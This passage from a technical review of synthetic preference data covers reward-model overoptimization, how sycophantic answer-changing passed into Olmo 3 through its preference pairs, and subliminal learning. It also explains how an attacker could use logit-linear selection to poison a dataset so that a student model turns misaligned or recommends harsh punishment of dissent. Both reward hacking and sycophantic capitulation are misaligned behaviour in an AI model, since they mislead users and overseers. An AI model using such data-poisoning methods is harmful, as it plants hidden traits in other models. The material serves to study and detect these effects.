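In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then selected responses with the smaller models and scored those responses with the large one. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the divergence between the selected responses and the original model's output, and a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The curve rises until d reaches a/(2b),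 then falls. Since d is 0.80 for four candidates and 2.4 for a thousand, generating 250 times as many candidates only about triples d. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested cautious ways of combining reward models, such as using the lowest score in the group or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. If three models score one response 9, 9 and 3 and another 6, 7 and 7, the first has the higher average, but the lowest-score rule picks the second. Combining models this way depends on at least one of them giving a flawed response a low score.

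*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that using an ensemble of reward models instead of a single one reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some flaws got through because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically.

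Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect this kind of mistake from the scores alone. If every judge overrates C by 2 points, the scores are the same as if C were 2 points better and the judges were right.

### Which rules the evidence favours

The best-supported rule is to require that the chosen response be good, not just better than the rejected one. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar score gaps but different absolute scores, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Students did 9.35 points better on average when trained on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 than on pairs where it scored 6 or less. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen response matters most, and it supports LLM-jp-4's minimum score for the top response. A minimum is even more important for SFT, because the student learns to imitate the top response even when all the candidates are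 bad.

Requiring a moderate minimum gap between scores also makes sense. In the normal example with one judge, the response with the higher score is better 69% of the time when the gap is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3. Stricter thresholds bring little further benefit. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tried minimum gaps from 1 to 5. Raising the minimum from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the student's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at 3. The experiment had no run without a threshold, but it suggests that training on a small set of clear pairs can work about as well as training on a large set of mixed ones.

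The evidence on which response to reject is less consistent. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled up to 200 responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. Taking more samples did not steadily improve any of the four student models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. The team then tried all 21 pairings of seven points in the score distribution. The most reliable choice was to reject a response about two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than pairing the best with the worst. Instead rejecting a response one standard deviation above the mean, which was nearly as good as the chosen one, gave only 34.6%.

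The worst of 200 responses is probably so odd that the student learns little by telling it apart from a good one. Training on best against worst produced the lowest loss of the six pairings Xiao and colleagues tracked, which they read as a sign of overfitting. They recommend pairing the best of all the samples, as the chosen response, with the worst of five random samples, as the rejected one. In a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position can't matter much. The worst of four is about 1.0 below, which means a pipeline with four candidates from one model can safely pair best with worst.

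Picking the rejected response at random often works about as well as picking the worst one. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison that found little difference. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a model on questions about images, and it averaged 61.01 when trained on the pairs with the largest score gap and 60.76 when trained on random pairs above a minimum gap. Random choice is riskier when most models in the pool are strong, as in Olmo 3's, where always rejecting the worst response helped. Another option is to compare the score gap with how much the two texts differ, as *DCRM* does, so that a pair isn't chosen for a large difference in style.

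Before dropping tied pairs, it can be worth having the judge compare the responses directly. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 could score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of the pairs tied. When it compared tied responses directly, it agreed with the reference scores on 78.5% of the pairs where those scores differed. On a matched set of pairs, direct comparison raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Some obviously bad responses in that set inflated both figures, and the advantage was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four responses with a limited number of calls.

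A judge's confidence is a less reliable filter when there are many candidates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often the judge's agreement with people fell as the confidence threshold rose, where 0 is ideal and 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-72B choosing between summaries, the figure was 0.14 with five candidates and 0.34 with 20. Having the judge pick a shortlist and then choose from it lowered the figure for 20 candidates to 0.02. A developer with 20 candidates could use the same two steps and leave an instruction out of the training data if the judge is still unsure.

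## Traits that pass through data the judges approve

Thresholds, length limits and panels of judges all check one response or one pair at a time, so they can miss a trait that the student picks up from the dataset as a whole. Suppose the winter panel had ranked B's explanation above D's, and a human reader would have agreed. The models behind B and D also differ in ways unrelated to winter, and thousands of such pairs can teach the student some of those differences.

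The best evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose preference data combines responses from a fixed pair of Qwen3 models with response pairs that GPT-4.1 helped select from a large pool. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) showed that training on this data made the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model much more likely to drop a correct answer when a user objected.

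### How Olmo 3 learned to give way

Blank and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic agreement and distinguish it from flattery. In their test, a model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." They used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly at first, so any change made the answer worse. A model's rate is the share of answers it changes, averaged over the 11 objections.

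The rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final reinforcement learning stage. To find the source, the team trained separate students on the two main parts of the preference data. The pairs that used Qwen3 32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected raised the rate to 38% (the paper's main text gives 35%). The pairs selected with GPT-4.1 raised it to only 21%.

When the user named a particular wrong answer, the model gave way about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. DPO therefore made the model yield more often only when the objection was vague.

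### Fifteen students with different teachers

Blank and colleagues then kept the prompts and changed the models that answered them. They trained 15 students on responses from pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models, always pairing models from the same family. These are some of the results, with each teacher's own rate in brackets:

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Ratio of the rates | Student's rate |
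|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 22.5 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 11 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 2.6 | 15.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 0.8 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 0.6 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.04 | 0.6% |

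The logarithm of the ratio accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). Swapping the labels on the first row's responses, as in the last row, almost eliminated the behaviour. But swapping is not a remedy, because that student also learned to answer like a much weaker model. It scored 39% on MMLU, compared with 58% for the student in the first row, partly because a fifth of its replies contained no readable choice within the length limit.

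The fit depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, whose very low rate produces all the extreme ratios. The published rates for the ten pairs without it give an R² of only about 0.2. The low rate also depends on the type of objection. When the user named a wrong answer, the two teachers hardly differed, with Qwen3 0.6B giving way 59% of the time and Qwen3 32B 54%.

The teachers' size could also explain the result, since the larger model is usually the more sycophantic one. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet choosing its responses doubled the student's rate of sycophancy, which fits size better than sycophancy. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the larger model is less sycophantic, and the student's rate rose only when the smaller model's responses were chosen. This fits sycophancy better, although the changes were small. The experiment leaves little doubt that the choice of teachers controls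 the student's sycophancy, but it is less certain that the teachers' own rates are the reason.

### Why the student learns the difference

In Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimum of the DPO loss, only the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions matters. So if teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R writes every rejected one, training most strongly reinforces the habits with the highest ratio of C's frequency to R's, even if they are rare in C. Suppose C opens 2% of its answers by conceding a point to the user and R opens 0.2% that way, a ratio of 10. If the shares were 60% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.2, and training would reinforce the habit much less, even though far more of the chosen responses contained it. This may be why Qwen3 4B, which rarely gives way, produced a more sycophantic student than OLMo 2 7B, which gives way almost half the time.

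A student can also overshoot its teacher. The student of the two Qwen3 models gave way 38% of the time, nearly three times as often as the more sycophantic of its teachers. Geng and colleagues' student also overshot, with its 81 headings.

SFT on the chosen responses, which has no rejected responses to push away from, raised the rate only to 21%. That is still above Qwen3 32B's own 13.6%, so imitation doesn't fully explain the increase either. Six other training methods that use both good and bad examples gave rates between 32% and 45%, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

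The formula describes only responses to the training prompts, which hardly ever include a user objecting to an answer. The student must therefore have carried over a difference between the teachers from ordinary requests to such objections, and the formula doesn't explain how.

### Looking for the bad examples

Blank and colleagues searched the data for examples that could have taught the behaviour directly. Only 4% of the pairs contain a multi-turn conversation. Using a keyword search, a model's review and their own reading, they narrowed the data to 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact. In all 11, both responses complied and differed only in quality.

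The student might instead have learned to favor agreement in general. As a test, Claude Sonnet 5 scored how strongly each response endorsed the user's view, without seeing which one was chosen. About 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. By this measure, the labels discouraged sycophancy, and a reviewer who checked the pairs one by one would have been right to approve them.

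Filtering the training data also failed. Blank and colleagues tried a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, described in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The method measures how training changed the model's internal activations on test questions, then looks for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in the same direction. Removing 30,000 pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing 60,000 had little effect on this one.

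A student trained on 10,000 random Qwen3 pairs had a rate of 14%, barely above the starting point. The rate was 27% with 50,000 pairs and 31% with 75,000, roughly the same as with the full dataset of about 260,000. Randomly discarding over 70% of the data therefore had little effect on the rate.

### Why a judged pool transfers less

In a pool of 23 models, many supply both chosen and rejected responses, so their habits partly cancel out. Blank and colleagues averaged the teachers' sycophancy rates separately for chosen and rejected responses, weighting each model by how many responses it supplied. The student trained on the judged pairs fell close to the line they had fitted to the fixed pairs. Some increase in sycophancy remains, probably because the most capable models win most often and tend to be more sycophantic.

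A second model family gave a similar result. The preference data for Tülu 3 comes entirely from a judged pool, and training on it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 11% to 7%. Training on the same prompts with responses from the two Qwen3 models instead raised the rate to 27%.

Blank and colleagues advise developers to choose teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or to use a judge and a large pool. Measuring the teachers first takes few resources compared with generating the data, but it protects only against traits the developer has thought to measure. All the student models in the study had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

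### Traits in number sequences

The Olmo 3 result arose by accident in a real pipeline, but earlier experiments had produced similar effects on purpose, using data that couldn't plausibly contain the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal more often. The same method also transmitted misaligned behaviour through data that looked harmless.

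Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. According to a passage quoted in the Stanford course slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026), numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Even with a shared base, the effect's reliability varies by model. It is reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two small open models, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). That paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

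The mechanism is still unclear. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, from Bau Lab, proposes that a model has too few internal dimensions to keep all its tokens separate, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Training a student on those numbers would then make it more likely to write "owl".

### When only the judge has the trait

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (March 2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested whether a judge can pass on a trait even though it writes none of the training text. They used two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge was told to love a particular animal. For each continuation, the researchers subtracted its log-probability under a neutral prompt from its log-probability under the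 animal prompt. The continuation with the highest difference became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response.

They trained one student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They then asked each student to pick its favourite from five animals, in 50 differently worded questions. The figures show how far each student's average preference for the animal moved, compared with a control whose judge had no favourite:

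| Animal | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

Both students learned from exactly the same text, so the labels must have carried the preference for cats and lions. There was almost no effect for pandas. SFT on the chosen sequences alone gave differences of only 1.2 to 2.3. A second round of judging and training strengthened the effect of SFT but weakened that of DPO for all three animals.

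Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as a channel of one bit per example. That understates what the judge contributed, because picking a best and a worst from five continuations allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. The larger limitation is that few pipelines judge this way. When the judge instead read two sequences and named the one that suited its "inner preferences", the transfer failed. If it had worked, the student with normal labels would have favoured the animal more than the student with reversed labels on well over half the questions. It did so on 0% of them for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With a judge that had been fine-tuned to love the animal and also had the prompt, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but still only 2% for cats.

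Results far below 50% mean that the labels changed the students, but not in the direction of the judge's preference. The experiment therefore shows that selection can transmit a trait if the selector scores responses by their probabilities. It gives little reason to think that an ordinary judge, which writes a verdict on quality, would transmit one by accident.

### Ordinary pairs that add up to a trait

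Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, turned this kind of score into a general method called logit-linear selection. It starts from an existing preference dataset and a system prompt s that describes the desired trait. A selector model scores each pair by how much the prompt increases its preference for the chosen response:

$$
w = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x, s)}{p(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}
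$$

If a prompt about loving owls raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.5 and that of the rejected one by 0.2, the pair's score is the difference, 0.3. The developer or an attacker keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student model on them without the prompt.

The method relies on the fact that the log-probability of a response under a system prompt is approximately the inner product of two vectors, one for the prompt and one for the request and response together. Adding a system prompt therefore shifts the model in some direction, and nearly every training pair points slightly towards that direction or slightly away from it. In their lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that fine-tuning moves the model roughly along the sum of its examples, so many weak contributions can combine into a strong one.

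Suppose each selected pair pushes the student towards the trait by 0.05 on average, with random variation of 1. Over 100 pairs, the total push is 5, which is smaller than the random variation of about 10. Over 25,000 pairs, it is 1,250, about eight times the random variation. A reviewer who reads 100 of the pairs has almost no chance of noticing the trait. The same reasoning would explain how Olmo 3 could learn sycophancy from pairs that look neutral.

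*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the main tests. OLMo 2 7B scored a standard preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, and the researchers kept the top tenth. In the animal tests, they removed every example that mentioned the animal. A student model trained on the remaining examples still warned of "the elephant in the bushes" when asked about household budgets. In the language tests, they kept only English examples, but the student answered in other languages. With a prompt about a despotic ruler, the student recommended punishing dissent harshly.

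The selected data also worked on students from other model families, which number sequences mostly did not. Using a judge unrelated to the student therefore does not fully protect against someone who chooses the data deliberately. The method is less suited to SFT data, where the examples point in less varied directions, but it can still work. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) assembles 6,575 datasets with hidden effects, some of them made by keeping only 150 of 50,000 rows.

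Blank and colleagues used the method to look for the most sycophantic of Olmo 3's Qwen3 pairs. Students trained on the top 25,000 pairs were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on a random 25,000. The method worked on Tulu 2.5. They attribute the weak result on Olmo 3 to its fixed pair of teachers, which spreads the signal over the whole dataset, so that no part contains much more of it than the rest.

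The choice of prompt also matters. A prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure raised the share of changed answers from 23% to 39%, while one telling it to be "extremely sycophantic" raised the share by less than 1 point.

### Recovering the hidden prompt

If a system prompt can describe what a dataset teaches, a search for that prompt might reveal the trait before anyone trains a student. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this with a method called SALVE. Suppose that a model wrote the data under a hidden prompt s*. The average loss of the same model on that data under any other prompt s is

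$$
\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).
$$

The divergence is zero when s equals s* and positive otherwise, so the hidden prompt fits the data best. Finding it among all possible texts is difficult.

SALVE first trains a "soft prompt", a list of vectors that replaces the system prompt and needn't correspond to any words. It then has the model repeat its system prompt, which puts the vectors into words. Finally, it builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data.

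Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences that Qwen2.5 7B had written under prompts about four animals. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words identified it in 17, and seven other search methods identified it in none. SALVE also identified the animal from data that had not changed a student model, such as data from Llama 3 models.

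Hu and colleagues then changed the training, either by adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only its input embeddings, and the Llama students acquired the preference too. The absence of a trait in a student is therefore weak evidence that its data is clean. Training only the embeddings doesn't involve LoRA, so the effect can't be purely an artifact of LoRA.

Detection was much harder when the teacher's trait came from a direct change to its activations instead of a prompt. SALVE named the animal in 22 of 108 such runs. In another 36, it considered a text with the right animal but chose a different one.

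The most relevant test for pipelines that rank responses used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 pairs that encouraged sycophancy or misalignment. Another model read each prompt recovered from the pairs and predicted how the student's behaviour would change. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually led to the right prediction, while prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did. The recovered prompts are messy, and one contains a promise to give only compliments followed by an admission of being judgmental about carbs.

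All of these datasets were built to contain a trait, and most of the traits have a prompt that describes them. Sycophancy in Olmo 3 came from two teachers with no special prompt, and a single recovered prompt may capture only the most obvious difference between them, such as length or quality. Even a recovered prompt that mentioned sycophancy might not reproduce the behaviour, since the explicit instruction had little effect in Blank and colleagues' test. Hu and colleagues name naturally occurring cases as the next step. For now, a developer can run behavioural tests on the student before and after preference training, as Blank and colleagues did, but this finds a trait only if someone thinks to test for it.

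## Repeated rounds and checks from outside the models

After training, a developer can run the whole pipeline again with the new student as a generator, a judge or both. If the student only generates, the standard for choosing answers stays the same, but if it also judges, each round's mistakes affect both the next candidates and the scores used to choose between them. Suppose student A learned from the winter pair, C over D, and now writes all four candidates. If three of them repeat C's claim about the Earth's distance from the Sun, judge A, which ranked that claim second in the first round, is unlikely to pick the fourth.

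### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave one model both jobs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the gradings, and the team kept those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new instructions.
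2. The current student wrote four answers to each instruction at temperature 0.7.
3. The same student scored every answer three times, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the software averaged the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a DPO pair, unless they tied.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| Student | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement with human rankings when judging | GSM8K |
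|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The student became a better judge over two rounds without any new grading examples, which suggested that the loop could keep improving itself. But most of its judging skill came from people. Without the original grading examples, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1%. Those examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds added 3. The test set had only 541 examples, so part of the 3-point gain could be chance.

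The win rates are also less impressive than they look because they don't adjust for length, and the answers became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues found little improvement in mathematics and reasoning, and they expected the gains to level off eventually.

### How many rounds help

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B for four self-rewarding rounds. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% in successive rounds. Its Arena-Hard score peaked at 9.4 in the third round and fell to 8.8 in the fourth.

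The team traced the slowdown to the preference pairs. As the student improved, its worst answers improved too, and the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold. With DPO, a student learns very little when the two responses are nearly identical.

To keep the gap between chosen and rejected responses from closing, the team took rejected responses from the original SFT model whenever they scored lower than the current student's worst response. This raised the win rate after four rounds to 25.7%. When the team also took chosen responses from a temporary model trained one step ahead, the win rate reached 27.9% in two rounds, with about the same computation. As with fixed pairs of generators, the student could learn to avoid its old style rather than its old mistakes.

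Repeated DPO can also make a model worse sooner. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the student's win rate against GPT-4.1-nano reached 28.7% in the second round and dropped to 23.4% in the third. The third-round win rate was 31.6% when the reference model was a plain average of earlier models, and 38.8% when it was a weighted average. But the judge of images and text in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) kept improving for four rounds, by about 10% in the first and 3% in each later one. A developer can therefore expect most of the benefit in the first two or three rounds, but should test the student after every round.

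### The gap between judging and answering

A model can learn from choosing among its own answers only if the chosen ones are better than its average answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap:

$$
\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)
$$

Here J(f) is the average quality of generator f's answers, and J(f_g) is the average quality after judge g has filtered or reweighted them. If A answers 60% of questions correctly and 70% of the answers it accepts are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. If only 60% of the accepted answers are correct, the gap is zero, and a student that imitates them becomes no more accurate. A judge with a gap of zero may still be good at catching mistakes that the generator no longer makes.

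Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds on school mathematics with four Qwen 1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every size. The students became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, so they had lost some rare correct answers.

On some tasks there was almost no gap from the start. Qwen2 72B answered 41% of factual questions correctly, and filtering its own answers added at most 0.3 points. A model that can't answer a factual question correctly usually can't pick out the correct answer either, and C's mistake about winter is an example. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is easier than solving, filtering raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. Greedy decoding leaves no gap on any task, because it produces only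 one answer to choose from.

A better judge can widen the gap again. Song and colleagues found a larger gap when a more capable model judged the same generator's outputs. In the four-round experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an outside judge with 13 billion parameters also produced a better student than self-judging, while a 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the slowdown with two equations. Answering and judging both improve in proportion to the gap between them, but answering improves faster, so the gap shrinks exponentially. Suppose 60% of A's own answers are correct, and 70% of the answers it selects. If each round raises the accuracy of its own answers by half the gap and that of its selected answers by a fifth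 of the gap, then over three rounds the gap falls from 10 points to 7, 4.9 and 3.4, while the accuracy of A's own answers rises from 60% to 65%, 68.5% and 71%. With more rounds, that accuracy approaches a limit of 76.7%. If A never became a better judge, the limit would be 70%.

The equations were fitted to experiments, not derived from how models learn. Sun and colleagues measured ability by the probability the model assigned to its own responses, and assumed that both abilities improve throughout. Their curves therefore level off but can never fall, although ability does fall in some real runs. The equations also imply that a limited amount of outside judging helps about equally in any round, which matched their experiments.

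### When agreement replaces correctness

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds. Their reward is the student's own log-probability for a response, not a judge's score. They assume that training can reach the best model under this reward, and that the student's most probable response always has at least some minimum probability and is clearly more probable than the next one. Under these assumptions, the student converges on its most probable responses, whether or not they are correct.

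The earlier question about the seasons shows the danger. The model gave the correct explanation in five wordings, each with a probability of 0.12, and the mistaken one in a single wording with a probability of 0.2. With one choice of settings, each round squares every response's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each of the other responses is rare enough to ignore, the mistaken explanation's share rises from 20% to 36% after one round, 61% after two and 92% after three.

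Real training on a model's own confidence can go wrong in the same way. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards based on confidence or on majority votes among a model's answers. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided the collapse. The study left out general-purpose self-rewarding like Yuan and colleagues' loop, so it is only indirect evidence about that method. In an early test of a different reward, a model that checked its own answers on a task where checking is easier than solving kept improving.

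In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined with all six. In one method, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote mathematics questions and treated its own majority answer as correct. The model's accuracy on a separate test peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. Over the same rounds, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model could no longer find some solutions that it once could.

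The team also developed an early warning that needs no labels. They trained a very small language model on each round's data and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's data. A difference close to zero served as the warning, because it meant the new data mostly repeated what the student had already learned. The warning came one to four rounds before accuracy peaked, and average final accuracy rose from 39.0% to 46.3% when training stopped soon after it. The measure detects novelty rather than correctness, so a stream of new mistakes would not trigger the warning.

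### Model collapse

A student can get worse over repeated rounds even if no judge makes a mistake. Researchers call this model collapse. It happens because a finite sample tends to miss rare text, so the next model learns that such text is even rarer.

A small simulation shows how. Suppose that there are ten good explanations of winter and that a model uses each with equal probability. In every round, the model writes 20 answers, and the next model copies the proportions in those answers. An explanation that appears in none of them gets a probability of zero and can never return. Each explanation has a 12% chance of disappearing in the first round. The table shows the average chance, over many runs, that two random answers use different explanations:

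| Round | New answers replace the old ones | New answers join the old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

With replacement, each round multiplies the variety by 1 − 1/20, which eventually brings it to zero. In the last column, the dataset starts with 20 human answers, two for each explanation, and keeps everything. By round t, the new batch is only one part in t + 1 of the data, so the average variety is multiplied by

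$$
1-\frac{1}{20\,(t+1)^2}.
$$

These losses shrink so quickly that the average never falls below 0.87. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast in trained models, which did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data. Proskurina and colleagues instead replaced the text in every round, and their model's general knowledge declined as its bias changed.

The result depends on keeping the real data and letting the dataset grow. If a developer trains on a fixed number of examples drawn from the growing pool, the human-written share of those examples keeps shrinking. Keeping old data limits the damage but doesn't improve the student. The 2024 experiments used sampled synthetic data and did not test deterministic generation, such as greedy decoding.

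A verifier, meaning any judge or program that accepts or rejects answers, can do more. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reliable verifier prevented the decline. An example shows how reliable it has to be. Suppose that 70% of a student's answers are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. About 78% of the accepted answers are then correct. If retraining is imperfect and the next student reaches only nine tenths of that accuracy, it is back at 70%, so this verifier is just reliable enough to prevent a decline.

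If the verifier accepted only 30% of wrong answers, accuracy would settle at 85%. If it accepted 85% of them, accuracy would decline towards zero, because the verifier would remove fewer errors than retraining adds. To prevent this decline in this example, the verifier must accept correct answers at least 1.11 times as often as wrong ones.

The calculation assumes that these rates never change, which is doubtful when the student is its own verifier. The rates can also differ between kinds of mistake. If judges accept C's fluent error more often than the correct explanation, each round of selection makes the error more common, even if the judges are right about most other answers. Filtering also can't recover an explanation that the student has stopped writing.

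### What an outside check can certify

Programs, proof checkers and people can reject mistakes that every model in the pipeline would accept. Each certifies something narrower than "this is a good answer":

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running code against tests | The right output on the tested inputs | Other inputs, security and readability |
| Comparing a final answer with a key | A match with the key | Faulty reasoning, lucky guesses and errors in the key |
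| A formal proof checker | That every step follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the original question |
| Human labels on a random sample | How often people agree with the dataset's labels, within a margin | Which labels outside the sample are wrong, and errors that people share |

*Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes early uses of checks from outside the models. In one, a model wrote programming puzzles with solutions, and an interpreter ran the solutions to filter them before training. In AlphaGeometry, a model proposed steps in geometry proofs and a symbolic engine verified the deductions.

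When most candidates are wrong, more wrong programs than correct ones can pass the tests. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 50 random tests 61% of the time. If one candidate in five is correct and the rest all have such a fault, only 29% of the programs that pass are correct. With 300 tests, 84% are correct. Tests of unusual inputs, such as an empty list, are often more useful than many random ones.

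Answer keys have a similar problem with guesses. If a model guesses four times at random on a four-option question, at least one guess will match the key 68% of the time, and the student will then imitate the invented reasoning behind that guess. Numerical answers are harder to guess, but the software must recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. Training code can also treat a majority vote among the model's own answers as a key, although the vote is not an outside check.

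A reliable check on the answers doesn't guarantee stable training either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems, rewarding them only for code that passed an automatic grader. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The pass rate also rose and fell in shorter runs with other random seeds and with a smaller model.

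Here the score itself collapsed, whereas over-optimizing against a flawed judge keeps the score rising while quality falls. Lin's explanation is that training narrowed the model to brittle patterns and overwrote its broader programming skills. Carrying forward the best checkpoint and shortening the next run left the larger model with a pass rate of 22.2% after ten short runs, compared with 11.8% for ordinary training, though the first figure averages only three seeds. Saving frequent checkpoints and testing them is still an easy precaution, whatever the source of the reward.

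### Auditing a sample of 400 pairs

No program can decide whether B's explanation would suit a twelve-year-old better than A's, so the outside check for pairs like this is a human audit. The developer draws pairs at random from the finished dataset, hides the chosen and rejected labels, shuffles the order of the responses in each pair and asks people which response is better.

Suppose that people agree with the dataset's label on 300 of 400 pairs, or 75%. The 95% interval is

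$$
0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} = 0.75 \pm 0.042,
$$

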